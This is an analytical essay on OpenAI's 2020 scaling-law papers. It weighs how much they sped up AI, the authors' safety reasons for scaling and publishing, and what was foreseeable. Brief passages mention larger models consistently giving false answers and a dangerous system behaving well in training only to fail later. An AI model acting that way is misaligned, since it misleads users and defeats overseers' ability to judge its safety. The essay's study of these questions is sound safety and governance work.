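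Some people were convinced of the value of scale before anyone had fitted a scaling curve for large language models. At OpenAI, Amodei argued in an internal essay called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" that intelligent behaviour comes mainly from giving a "large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" a rich environment and a suitable training process. He compared this to making a snowflake, which requires setting up the right conditions, supplying enough material and waiting, rather than assembling bits of ice.

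The essay stayed inside OpenAI until 2026, when the journalist Kevin Roose published the first 10 of its more than 25 pages while promoting his book *The AGI Chronicles*. Several early employees told him that it had convinced them that scale mattered more than they had thought. He writes that the essay "may have started the AI race", because OpenAI began enlarging its language models to test the idea, which led to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

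That is a large claim, and Roose hedges it. The employees' memories are good evidence that the essay influenced colleagues, but the employees were looking back after scaling had made OpenAI famous. Amodei's description suggests that the essay led less directly to GPT-2. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that it "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". The essay's date is also uncertain. Roose places it in 2017, before the first GPT model. Amodei also dates the hypothesis to 2017, but he remembers writing the essay just after GPT-1 came out, which would make it 2018. On either date, the essay preceded the January paper by more than a year.

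If Roose is right, the papers deserve less credit for OpenAI's decision to scale, because its leaders already believed what the papers later supported. Without the papers, Amodei would still have written his essay, but he would have had to argue for a very expensive model with an analogy about snowflakes and some earlier experiments, against colleagues who wanted to go more slowly. The measurements could still have turned a plan that some leaders liked into one that OpenAI carried out in early 2020, but no record of that decision shows how much they mattered.

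Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, had already made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and wrote that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". His examples included chess, where a program relying on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, and Go, where a similar pattern followed about 20 years later. He also cited speech recognition, where statistical methods had overtaken systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

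Sutton expected more computation because its price keeps falling, so a laboratory director could accept his whole essay and still wait for cheaper chips. He gave no equation or estimate of what a larger budget would achieve. The 2020 papers gave a reason to spend more right away, because they predicted the loss for each budget. They also applied to one kind of model, whereas Sutton's advice covers search as well as learning and doesn't single out language.

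### Testing the arguments against the dates

One can argue that the papers mattered little because an equivalent result was on its way and working products persuaded more people than equations did. The first reason holds for the equation that predicts performance from model size and data, since Rosenfeld's group published one four months before OpenAI did. It is weaker for the forecast from compute, because the closest earlier studies stopped at far smaller language models.

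The Baidu study also shows that a published curve could do little by itself. It was public from December 2017 and explicitly recommended scaling, yet more than two years passed before anyone trained a language model as large as GPT-3. The delay could mean that the January paper's extra evidence was essential. It could also mean that companies do not act on curves, in which case the January paper would have had little effect on them either.

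Companies' later behaviour supports the second reading. Top leadership at Google and Meta acted only after ChatGPT was released. The response to GPT-3 is harder to interpret, because the model came out so soon after the January paper that no one could see how rivals would have responded to the scaling results alone.

GPT-3's influence is good evidence that publishing the scaling papers mattered little, but much weaker evidence that the research itself mattered little. OpenAI relied on its scaling results when it planned GPT-3, so the research deserves some of the credit for GPT-3's influence. Anyone who argues that the papers were unimportant because GPT-3 was more persuasive has to explain why OpenAI would have built GPT-3 at the same time and size without that research.

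The opposite argument is that the research sped up the whole field, because few people believed in scale and OpenAI was unusual in having both the conviction and the chips to test it. Many of OpenAI's own researchers doubted Amodei's plan, and if Google hesitated even after seeing GPT-3, it might have taken years to run such an experiment unprompted. An academic group could have found the law in small models, but it could not have built a GPT-3 to show that the trend continued.

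The rivals' hesitation is a good argument that the research mattered inside OpenAI. But it largely undermines the case that publication mattered, because they could already read the January paper and had seen GPT-3. The more stubborn they were, the longer an independent discovery would have taken, but the less the published papers can have influenced them.

DeepMind is a partial exception, since it put more resources into language models after GPT-3. But the lab could get the idea from Geoffrey Irving's memo without the published papers, and keeping the papers private would not have stopped people from changing jobs and taking the idea with them.

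The dates therefore suggest that doing the research had a larger effect than publishing it, and that publishing the forecast affected spending more than publishing the allocation rule did. The dates do not show how large these effects were.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how far the answer depends on assumptions. Suppose that, without OpenAI's papers, another group would have published an equivalent result t months after January 2020. Suppose also that a fraction f of the later acceleration passed through publication, while the rest came through GPT-3, ChatGPT and other routes that secrecy would have left open. If everything had depended on publication, keeping the papers private would have delayed AI development by t months. If only a fraction did, a rough estimate is:

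Speed-up from publication = f × t

The values below are illustrations, not estimates from data:

| Months until an equivalent result (t) | f = 10% | f = 25% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 12 | 1.2 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 2.4 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The low value of t is the gap between the January paper and the GPT-3 paper, which included its own scaling curve. The high value is roughly the time from the Baidu study to the January paper, and also from the January paper to Chinchilla. The values of f are not based on any comparable evidence. If f is 10%, products and rumours caused nearly all of the change, and if it is 50%, publication caused half.

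Estimates of how much the papers sped up progress range from about 12 days to a year. If compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a 12-day speedup means about 5% more compute at a given time, and a one-year speedup means four times as much. People who agree on every date in the record could therefore honestly disagree about whether the effect was trivial or very serious.

t and f probably move in opposite directions, so some combinations are more plausible than others. If the field was full of sceptics, an equivalent result would have taken a long time to appear, but few companies would have acted on the papers, so t is high and f is low. If many laboratories were ready to scale, f is higher, but one of them would soon have found the result itself, so t is lower. The table gives about two months in both cases.

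The papers could have brought the change forward by a full year only if laboratories were slow to find the trend themselves but quick to act once they had read about it. This is possible, since following a published trend is easier than discovering one, but Google's response to GPT-3 does not look quick.

The formula covers only the choice to publish. If OpenAI had never done the research, any delay to GPT-3 would count as well. A six-month delay, for example, could have set back the projects that copied GPT-3 by about six months, even if their developers had never read a scaling-law paper. The formula does not work for the choice to withhold only the allocation rule, because publishing that rule may have caused a slowdown.

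Nobody has measured t, f or the delay to GPT-3. Unpublished scaling experiments at Google or DeepMind from 2019 and 2020 would help to narrow the estimate of t. Budget proposals from the same period would help to estimate f if they showed whether researchers asking for chips had cited the January paper, GPT-3 or both. OpenAI's internal discussions of GPT-3 could show whether the plan would have gone ahead without the curves.

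The calculation also assumes that a lead, measured in months, stays the same size. It could grow if early success attracted money and researchers that sped up later work. It could also shrink, because developers who started later would have had cheaper, faster chips and might have caught up. That possibility matters for the authors' reasons for scaling early.

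## Why the authors did the work and published it

Three decisions led to the effects described so far. A group at OpenAI chose to measure how performance depends on scale, the laboratory chose to train far larger models, and the authors chose to publish their measurements. A good reason for one decision can be a poor reason for another, or even a reason against it.

The authors and their colleagues have given five reasons. They hoped a forecast would make people take safety seriously, and they wanted language models capable enough for a new safety method. They thought a careful developer should scale first and use its lead to work on safety. Some people at OpenAI also argued that others would build such models anyway, or that using the available chips early would prevent a more dangerous jump later. Nearly all of these statements concern the research or the larger models rather than publication.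 Most date from 2022 or later, when several of the speakers ran a company built on scaling, so the few earlier ones deserve extra weight.

### A forecast to make people take safety seriously

In a 2024 conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them said that OpenAI's safety team worked on scaling because it believed that if it could forecast where AI was going, other people would take the team and its concern with safety seriously.

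The founders also say that when they entered the field in the mid-2010s, many AI researchers still remembered the "AI winter", when grand promises had failed and funding had dried up, and distrusted ambitious claims. One founder who came from physics says that concern for safety depends on first accepting that AI "could actually be really powerful". Someone who expects AI to stay weak has no reason to worry about controlling it. A measured trend might change that person's mind where general arguments rarely had.

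Before the scaling work, the group had tried restating worries about advanced AI as research problems in ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Schulman, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and two others did this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. A founder who worked on the paper calls it almost a political project. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support, and the team looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. He doubts the paper named the right problems, but thinks it helped establish that there was something real to work on. It also carried little of the risk that scaling research did, because a list of unsolved safety problems does not show anyone how to build a stronger system.

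Amodei then turned to forecasting. In May 2018 he and Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" on OpenAI's blog. They estimated how much compute the largest training runs had used since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months. It had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. They concluded that as long as this trend continued, people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day.

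That post covered only what went into the models. It could not show what the extra compute would buy, and the January 2020 paper supplied the missing half. A doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 11.5 a year. By the January equation, this lowers the loss by 11% a year:

11.5^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89

Growth later slowed to roughly fourfold a year, which gives a 7% reduction by the same equation. A safety researcher could use the two pieces of work together, but not either one alone, to estimate roughly when better models would arrive.

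Governments and companies later used compute as this reason would suggest. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, about 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also sets its threshold at 10^26. One practical advantage of such thresholds is that a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) rose fourfold. That schedule assumes that abilities grow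 fairly steadily with compute, so it depends on the 2020 findings more than the laws do.

However, a forecast can also persuade people who want to build the thing it predicts. It also isn't clear that the forecast moved governments. One founder remembers White House officials telling the company in 2023 that they had their eye on it, and says nobody would have expected this in 2018. But by 2023 ChatGPT was in wide use and the January paper was more than three years old. ChatGPT seems to have caught the attention of politicians, much as it did with company boards.

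Legislators can also set the thresholds without the papers' exponents, as long as they believe that more compute generally makes a model more capable. Total compute is a crude measure of capability anyway. A threshold of 7 × 10^23 operations would have covered Megatron-Turing NLG but missed Chinchilla, which was the better model.

A defender of publication could argue that officials moved quickly in 2023 because researchers had spent five years making it normal to track compute. This is plausible, and it is the best argument for publishing the trend. But it doesn't justify publishing the rule for dividing a compute budget, because that rule adds nothing to a warning about where AI is heading.

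### Models capable enough for human feedback

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Brown and others published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to do what that model predicts people will prefer. The team used this method to teach a simple simulated figure to do a backflip. In their experiments, people had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did.

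Amodei wanted to try RLHF on language because a backflip involves nothing like human values. The first GPT model was too limited for this. He told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In the Anthropic conversation five years later, a founder went further, calling RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up".

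The 2019 remark is among the best evidence of motive, because Amodei made it before GPT-3 and long before Anthropic had a history to defend. But he was explaining why OpenAI was building larger language models, not why it would measure scaling laws, let alone publish them.

He gave the Future of Life Institute a broader version in 2022, comparing large models to infrastructure. An AI company needs an office and a computing cluster whatever it means to do with them, and he saw the underlying model similarly. In his view, the model starts out blank and probably unaligned, and what matters is what developers then do with it. Daniela Amodei added that models of different sizes have different safety problems. A small model asked the same question repeatedly may drift into nonsense. Some larger models instead seemed to give a false answer consistently, and only rewording the question exposed it.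 Researchers who worked only with small models would not have seen this.

By September 2019, OpenAI had some evidence about how large a model had to be for training on human feedback to work. That month, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, including Brown, Radford, Amodei and Christiano, reported applying the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model learned to continue a text in a requested style, but when they trained it to write summaries, it mostly copied sentences from the original. In 2022, however, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, trained on human feedback with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. So the method could greatly improve a model smaller than the largest GPT-2.

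Other results support the case for larger models. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF made small models worse at a range of standard tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Anthropic's next method, constitutional AI, has a model compare its own behaviour with a written list of principles. A founder explains in the Anthropic conversation that early versions were complicated, and that the team simplified them by relying on language models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which weak models lack. These methods therefore did need more capable models. The experiments suggest that they needed tens of billions of parameters rather than 175 billion, though nobody could have known that in 2019.

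Two objections remain even if the need was real. RLHF later made language models pleasant enough to sell, so the safety method that gave OpenAI a reason to scale also helped create the market for larger models. The comparison with an office is misleading, because an office doesn't become more dangerous as it gets bigger, and rivals don't rush to copy it.

Some alignment researchers doubt that experiments on current models can teach the most important lessons, because a dangerous system may behave well throughout training and fail only once it is more capable. Years of good results would then be weak evidence of safety. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI who had commented on drafts of the January paper, replied to such critics in 2022 that the disagreement is largely about facts. He thought OpenAI's leaders expected powerful AI to arrive more gradually than the critics did, had more hope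 for experimental safety work that depends on capable models, and worried more about bad actors. If he is right, the strength of this reason depends on how sound the forecast of gradual change is.

### Scaling first and using the lead

After GPT-2, Amodei accepted that larger language models could worsen the dangers OpenAI had just warned about. According to Hao, he argued that OpenAI should therefore scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, and Altman agreed. On this reasoning, a careful laboratory that built such a model first would have time to study it and make it safe before a careless one caught up. OpenAI's Charter, adopted in April 2018, similarly says that OpenAI must work at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough.

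The argument has a cost that a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose rivals would have built such a model on their own after t months, but after seeing the leader's model they manage it in r months. The leader's head start is r months, and the rivals arrive t − r months earlier than they otherwise would have:

| Case | Months until rivals would have arrived unprompted (t) | Months until they copy the leader (r) | Leader's head start | Rivals' speed-up |
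|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its methods private | 24 | 12 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Leader publishes useful details | 24 | 9 | 9 months | 15 months |

The numbers are invented, but the relationship holds whenever rivals respond to the leader. Each month that a publication takes off r shortens the leader's head start by a month and speeds up everyone else by a month. Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety therefore has a strong reason to keep their methods secret.

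OpenAI did not use its lead as Amodei had proposed, and instead began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of introducing it. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained privately to board members. They believed that Altman had already settled the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 while letting people who disagreed think they still had a say. Amodei did not have the power to hold the model back, which partly excuses the plan's failure, but the plan had depended on control over release from the start.

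Anthropic gave the idea of holding back a fairer trial. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its paper on constitutional AI appeared that December. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and what was already available had narrowed. So a developer that controls its own releases can hold back for most of a year and use the time for research. But ChatGPT came out during that period and the wider race began without Anthropic, so the delay gave the rest of the world very little extra time.

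### The belief that others would do it anyway

Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until early 2021, later described a view he had often encountered there, that better hardware and research done elsewhere mostly determine when risky AI arrives, so OpenAI's own contribution to the pace matters little. On this view, who builds the technology and how they build it matter much more. If that is right, a safety-minded group that refuses to scale delays risky AI very little and leaves the decisions to people who care less about safety.

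Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that, with large language models, "it seems like everyone has one nowadays". He mentioned DeepMind and Google, and models from China, South Korea and Israel. But these models appeared after GPT-3, and several of their makers were responding to it. They show how quickly others could follow, but not when others would have started on their own. The historical evidence on that is mixed.

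Even if scaling is certain to happen anyway, one laboratory can make it happen two years sooner, and two years could matter a great deal to governments and safety researchers who are trying to prepare. A reckless company can also argue that scaling will happen anyway, just as a careful one can. If several companies each scale because they expect the others to, they create the race they expected.

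This reason is also hard to reconcile with the previous one. If rivals are close behind, the leader's head start is too short to be of much use, and if they are far behind, the technology was not about to arrive anyway. Both reasons can hold only if rivals are a year or so behind. Even then, the leader gains some months with a powerful model, but everyone else loses some months of preparation. People who accept this trade think researchers learn far more from a month with a capable model than from a month without one, while people who reject it think the rest of the world has more to do in that month than a single laboratory does. It is hard to see how anyone could have settled this in 2019, since it depends on how much useful safety research was possible at the time.

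### Using the available hardware early

A hardware overhang is computing power that AI developers could use but have not yet used. Suppose the largest training run uses a thousandth of the computing power a determined company could buy. If someone then discovers that scaling works and spends the full amount, compute jumps a thousandfold at once and, by the January equation, the loss falls by 29%. If developers had instead grown their runs tenfold at a time, each step would have lowered the loss by about 11%, and people would have had a chance to react after each one. It may therefore be safer to use up the spare computing power early.

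Christiano wrote in 2022 that this had been a fairly common argument and motivation in OpenAI's early days. Altman made a version of it in his February 2023 blog post *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, where he said he preferred powerful AI to come soon and develop slowly, partly because a later start would leave a larger overhang. Neither statement shows that Kaplan, McCandlish or Amodei had this in mind when they wrote the papers, so of the five reasons, this one has the least evidence connecting it to the authors.

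The argument's main weakness is that it treats the stock of chips as fixed. When laboratories use more chips, manufacturers make more and cloud companies build more data centres, as the enormous capital spending of 2026 shows. Early scaling may therefore use up one overhang while creating the industry that supplies the next. Altman later looked for investors to expand chip production, which would add to the stock he had wanted to use up. The argument also assumes that gradual progress will not reach a dangerous level before anyone is ready. The research group AI Impacts looked for similar overhangs in earlier technologies and found no clear precedent.

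Christiano's judgement was more divided than people on either side tend to admit when they quote him. In hindsight he thought the effect was real, and that AI would now arrive when computing power was more expensive, which would slow its later growth. He guessed that this benefit outweighed all the extra direct safety work that a slower pace would have allowed in those years. But he still thought the overall argument was wrong, because faster progress also left the safety community less time to grow, which he considered a larger loss. He suspected that people at OpenAI had believed the argument partly because it suited them.

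### The decision to publish

The five reasons support the three decisions very unequally:

| Reason | Doing the research | Training larger models | Publishing the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast makes people take safety seriously | Strong support | Needed only to test the forecast | Supports publishing the trend, but not the budget rule |
| RLHF needs capable models | Helps to choose a size | Strong support | No support |
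| A careful developer should gain a lead | Support | Strong support | Counts against it |
| Others would do it anyway | Little bearing | Support | Makes publishing look less harmful |
| Early use avoids an overhang | Little bearing | Support | Weak support, if it leads others to use their chips sooner |

Only the first is a positive reason to publish, since a forecast can't change the minds of people who never see it. But OpenAI could have briefed officials and safety researchers privately, or published only the curves.

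In February 2020 Hao published an article about OpenAI in *MIT Technology Review*, after spending three days at its office. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she found a gap between what OpenAI professed in public and how it behaved in private. That is a reason to be wary of any purely public-spirited account of the January paper, but it doesn't explain why the paper appeared.

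None of the main authors is known to have explained the decision to publish. Rosenfeld's group had released similar results in September 2019, so OpenAI had less to gain from secrecy. Academic habit may also have played a part. Professors normally publish their findings, and Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University who listed that affiliation on the paper. OpenAI also competed for researchers who wanted their work to be seen. These explanations are guesses, but they need fewer assumptions than any theory in which publication was part of a safety plan.

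The paper reads like the work of physicists who were pleased to have found a regularity. In their closing discussion, Kaplan and colleagues compare their equations to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules, and they hope for a deeper theory from which the equations would follow. They suggest testing the laws on images, audio and video, and checking whether lower loss improves performance on useful tasks. They also call for more research on splitting large models across many machines, and write that "big models may be more important than big data". The discussion does not address misuse, competition between laboratories or any other effect on society.

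Four months later, several of the same people helped write the GPT-3 paper, which has a long section on misuse, bias and energy use, so they were clearly able to discuss such effects. But comparing the two papers is a little unfair, because the NeurIPS conference, where the GPT-3 paper later appeared, had begun that year to require a statement on broader impact. Technical papers in January 2020 did not normally include one.

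The authors also discussed their work with people who worried about AI. Kaplan and colleagues thank eleven people for discussions and comments on drafts. They include Christiano, who worked on alignment; Olah, who worked on understanding the insides of neural networks; Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work; Hernandez, who had co-written "AI and Compute"; and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research. Later that year, Cotra circulated a long report that used the amount of compute transformative AI would need to estimate when it might arrive. The safety team's forecasting was meant to support this kind of work.

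Any of these readers could have asked whether the paper should be published, or published in full. The acknowledgements don't show whether anyone did, but they rule out the excuse that nobody who understood the concern saw the paper in time. They also make it less likely that safety researchers thought publishing was reckless then, since it is hard to imagine all of them staying silent about something they thought plainly dangerous.

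#### GPT-2 and the Charter

OpenAI had recently treated publication as a safety question. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model because people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It also wanted to start a discussion in the field. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting debate as the most attention-grabbing in AI governance that year. OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones in May and August. The full model followed in November, after the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

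Some of Anthropic's future founders worked on that release. One of them recalls in the Anthropic conversation that he used GPT-2 to write fake news articles in an airport in England and messaged Amodei that it might have huge policy implications. Less than a year later, people from the same circle published the scaling laws, and no one has described a comparable delay for safety reasons.

This is partly because GPT-2 was a finished tool that a stranger could misuse the day it came out. OpenAI could release a small version, watch what people did with it, and then decide about the next. A scaling curve harms nobody directly, though it could do harm by encouraging other laboratories to build more powerful systems, which takes years and is hard to trace to a paper. A staged release would have taught OpenAI little about that harm, and OpenAI could not have taken the idea back. Even with GPT-2,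 OpenAI withheld the model but published the finding that a larger model trained on more text had gained surprising abilities. The scaling papers follow the same pattern of making the idea public.

The Charter gave only loose guidance on publication. In it, OpenAI committed to publishing most of its AI research for the time being, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The January paper's forecasts are useful for policy, but its rule for allocating compute is the kind of work OpenAI expected to withhold one day, and the Charter has no test for a paper that contains both.

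One of the founders compares early believers in powerful AI to Leo Szilard, the physicist who in 1939 took the possibility of a nuclear bomb seriously while Enrico Fermi resisted it. He may not have intended it, but the comparison also bears on publishing. Because Szilard believed the forecast, he urged other physicists to keep their results on chain reactions private. His example suggests that people who really expect a technology to be powerful should be slower to publish. That may not be enough, because others can publish anyway, as a group in Paris did that spring.

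### The charge of "moderate accelerationism"

In 2025 a critic from within the AI safety community made the harshest case against the group. The critic argued that Amodei and the colleagues who followed him to Anthropic had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, speeding up AI while offering flawed arguments that this would make it safer. The critic granted that the January paper contained nothing dangerous in itself, but objected that it drew competitors' attention to scaling, which made no sense for people who wanted gradual development and more time for safety. In the critic's view, anyone who publishes such a paper is working as a capabilities researcher, whatever team they belong to.

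For contrast, the critic points to a paper by Timnit Gebru, then at Google, and several colleagues. In 2021 they asked how big language models should be allowed to become, and wrote mostly about the risks. The critic would expect a worried researcher to write about scale this way.

The essay's author says that it is not a balanced analysis, skips many nuances, and leaves out good things Anthropic's staff have done. The author also concedes that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of Transformers at OpenAI, and that Radford and others had no special connection to safety. The essay's boldest claim is that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This is a guess about the effect of everything OpenAI did, so it can't serve as an estimate of the two papers' effect.

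Christiano had already answered a milder form of the charge in 2022. He agreed that OpenAI had sped up AI, that this was a significant downside and that the organisation had not considered it properly. He said safety-minded staff had objected to several of these decisions. But he thought critics greatly overestimated the damage to date, and guessed that a full year of acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

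By the previous section's estimates, the papers sped up AI progress by between 12 days and a year. If risk grows in proportion to time lost, Christiano's upper limit implies that a 12-day speed-up would raise the risk by up to 0.03 percentage points. For eight billion people, that is an expected loss of up to about 2.6 million lives. This figure combines two rough guesses and may be far too high, but it shows why people who take the risk seriously will not dismiss even a small speed-up, and why a modest effect is not a full defence of the papers.

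The accelerationist label fits building the larger models better than publishing the papers. Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale quickly and its rivals to stay behind, but publishing helped the rivals. An accelerationist plan therefore explains the January paper no better than his stated safety plan does. The more likely failing is that people who had thought hard about whether to build large models thought much less about the effects of publishing a paper about them.

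### What the authors have said and done since

The group's practice on publishing changed within a few years. In February 2022, several of the authors wrote with Ganguli and colleagues that predictable improvement helps drive the rapid development of large models. A year later, Anthropic announced a policy on capabilities research under which it would probably have kept the rule for dividing a compute budget to itself. None of the main authors appears to have said publicly that publishing the rule in 2020 was a mistake.

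They also began to consider limits on scaling. One founder recounts in the Anthropic conversation discussing the idea with Christiano in late 2022. The two first thought of capping model size until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap that somebody would later lift seemed odd to them, so they turned to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and precautions. They also thought other companies would be more likely to adopt the scheme if it came from a third party, and Christiano designed it. Anthropic announced its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, soon after he presented his.

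The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the same reasoning as the 2019 argument about leads, that a careful company can wait only while it is ahead.

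Amodei still held that others would build the technology regardless. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, he wrote of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Kaplan sounded more worried about where AI was going. He told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that people would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors, a step he considered extremely risky.

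By September 2026 Amodei was arguing that the industry should control its speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI systems across the industry. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had no part in the 2020 papers, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules about a week earlier. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that on the same weekend OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research.

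Amodei's essay departs from the earlier argument that nobody could stop AI development, but by less than it first seems. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was letting in the evaluators. The slower pace depends on other companies and governments agreeing to it, and Anthropic has meanwhile promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. He now thinks developers could slow down together, but he has not said that one of them should have slowed down alone, which is what his critics wanted from him in 2020.

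## What could have been predicted in January 2020

A critic who says that the authors should have foreseen the AI boom has to say which part of it. Larger models had to keep improving. Other laboratories had to be able to build them, and then had to want to. Investors had to pay for all this on a scale the field had never seen. The authors might also have foreseen that their rule for dividing a compute budget would fail. The evidence available in January 2020 was strong for some of these predictions and almost absent for others:

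| Prediction | What happened | Foreseeable in January 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models would keep improving | GPT-3's loss landed close to the curve | Yes for loss, only vaguely for abilities |
| Other laboratories could build them | Several did in 2021 | Yes |
| They would choose to | Some did within about a year and a half of GPT-3, but most company boards waited for ChatGPT | Some imitation, but not its timing or extent |
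| Investment would reach its later size | Four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 | No |
| The budget rule would prove wrong | DeepMind replaced it in March 2022 | Its eventual failure, yes; that it was already failing, only with more experiments |

Only forecasts made before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 bear directly on the decision to publish the January paper. Later forecasts are still a useful check, because if well-informed people missed something even after seeing GPT-3, it is hard to blame the paper's authors for missing it four months earlier.

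### Reactions before GPT-3

The clearest reaction from those four months is in the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research for people working on AI safety. The issue probably dates from February 2020, because it reports a Microsoft language model announced that month as news and does not mention GPT-3. Its reviewer wrote that the January paper made him "very optimistic about improvements in language modelling", because the steady power law implied that models would get better with more data, compute and parameters. He was wary of drawing conclusions about human-level AI, or even about other narrow fields, and wanted to see whether the pattern held for images, sound and reinforcement learning.

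A second reviewer covered the earlier paper by Rosenfeld's group and noted that it agreed well with the later one. A third described ZeRO and DeepSpeed, Microsoft software that splits the memory a model needs evenly among many chips. Microsoft said the software could train models with over 100 billion parameters and had used it to train one with 17 billion. The reviewer thought it might not see heavy use until models in general were larger.

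Within weeks of publication, safety researchers could read about both the forecast and the software for acting on it in the same newsletter. None of the three reviewers asked whether this might speed up AI dangerously. Three people are a small sample, and a short summary leaves little room for such worries. Still, these readers would have been among the first to object, and the reaction to the paper itself was closer to enthusiasm.

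### Better models, and who could build them

Kaplan and colleagues made the best forecast of GPT-3's loss, and they expected the trend to continue well beyond the compute that GPT-3 would use. Continued improvement was their main claim, so they can't say they didn't foresee it.

Outsiders were less sure, including some who wanted to believe it. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-3 surprised him. He knew the scaling papers, but the results of several large models from other laboratories had made him think that the curves were starting to bend. He had expected that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. He wrote this after GPT-3 and has edited the essay since, so it is a recollection rather than a dated forecast, though it is easier to believe because he is admitting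 a mistake.

Abilities were much harder to forecast than loss. Gwern asks whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's new skills would appear where they did, and answers that he knows of nobody. He then extends GPT-3's curve to a model trained with a thousand times the compute:

GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

A thousand times the compute: 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 1.24

He could work out the second loss to two decimal places, but he didn't know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and he knew of nobody who did.

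His essay also mixes units in a way that makes the problem look easier than it was. He says GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was closer to a quarter. The jump in ability that so impressed him came from a smaller change in loss than he thought.

Even people who had read the GPT-3 paper disagreed about what it showed. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote in late May that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2" and that its paper was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable that year. He argued that everyone already knew from GPT-2 what size could do. OpenAI's main new result was few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model picks up the task without further training. He pointed out that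 on many tests the few-shot scores had nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, or were too noisy to show a trend, even though the loss fell smoothly.

He was right that smooth improvement in loss did not mean smooth progress on every task. He also expected that anyone who wanted a practical tool would always prefer fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. In his own work, spending a few days preparing examples had given better results than anything he could do without them. That prediction held up poorly, because after ChatGPT very large numbers of people got useful work out of a model by typing a request, though OpenAI had first trained that model further on human feedback. In November 2021 he was still complaining, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), that everyone else seemed either too impressed by scaling or not impressed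 enough.

It was easier to predict whether rivals could build such models. The budget rule and its constants had been published, and Google had invented the Transformer. By January 2020 Nvidia had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters and Google one with 11 billion, both far larger than GPT-2. A run of GPT-3's size would cost several million dollars, which any large technology company could afford. The engineering would be difficult, but nobody at OpenAI had good reason to think that only OpenAI could do it.

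### Whether rivals would follow

Being able to build a large model is different from deciding to, and here the evidence of early 2020 conflicted.

Model sizes were already rising. The largest well-known language model went from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Microsoft's 17 billion in February 2020, an elevenfold increase in a year. One year is a short trend, and each larger model needed someone to approve more spending. But a person extrapolating from that growth in February 2020 would have expected someone to build a model with about 190 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 had, by early 2021.

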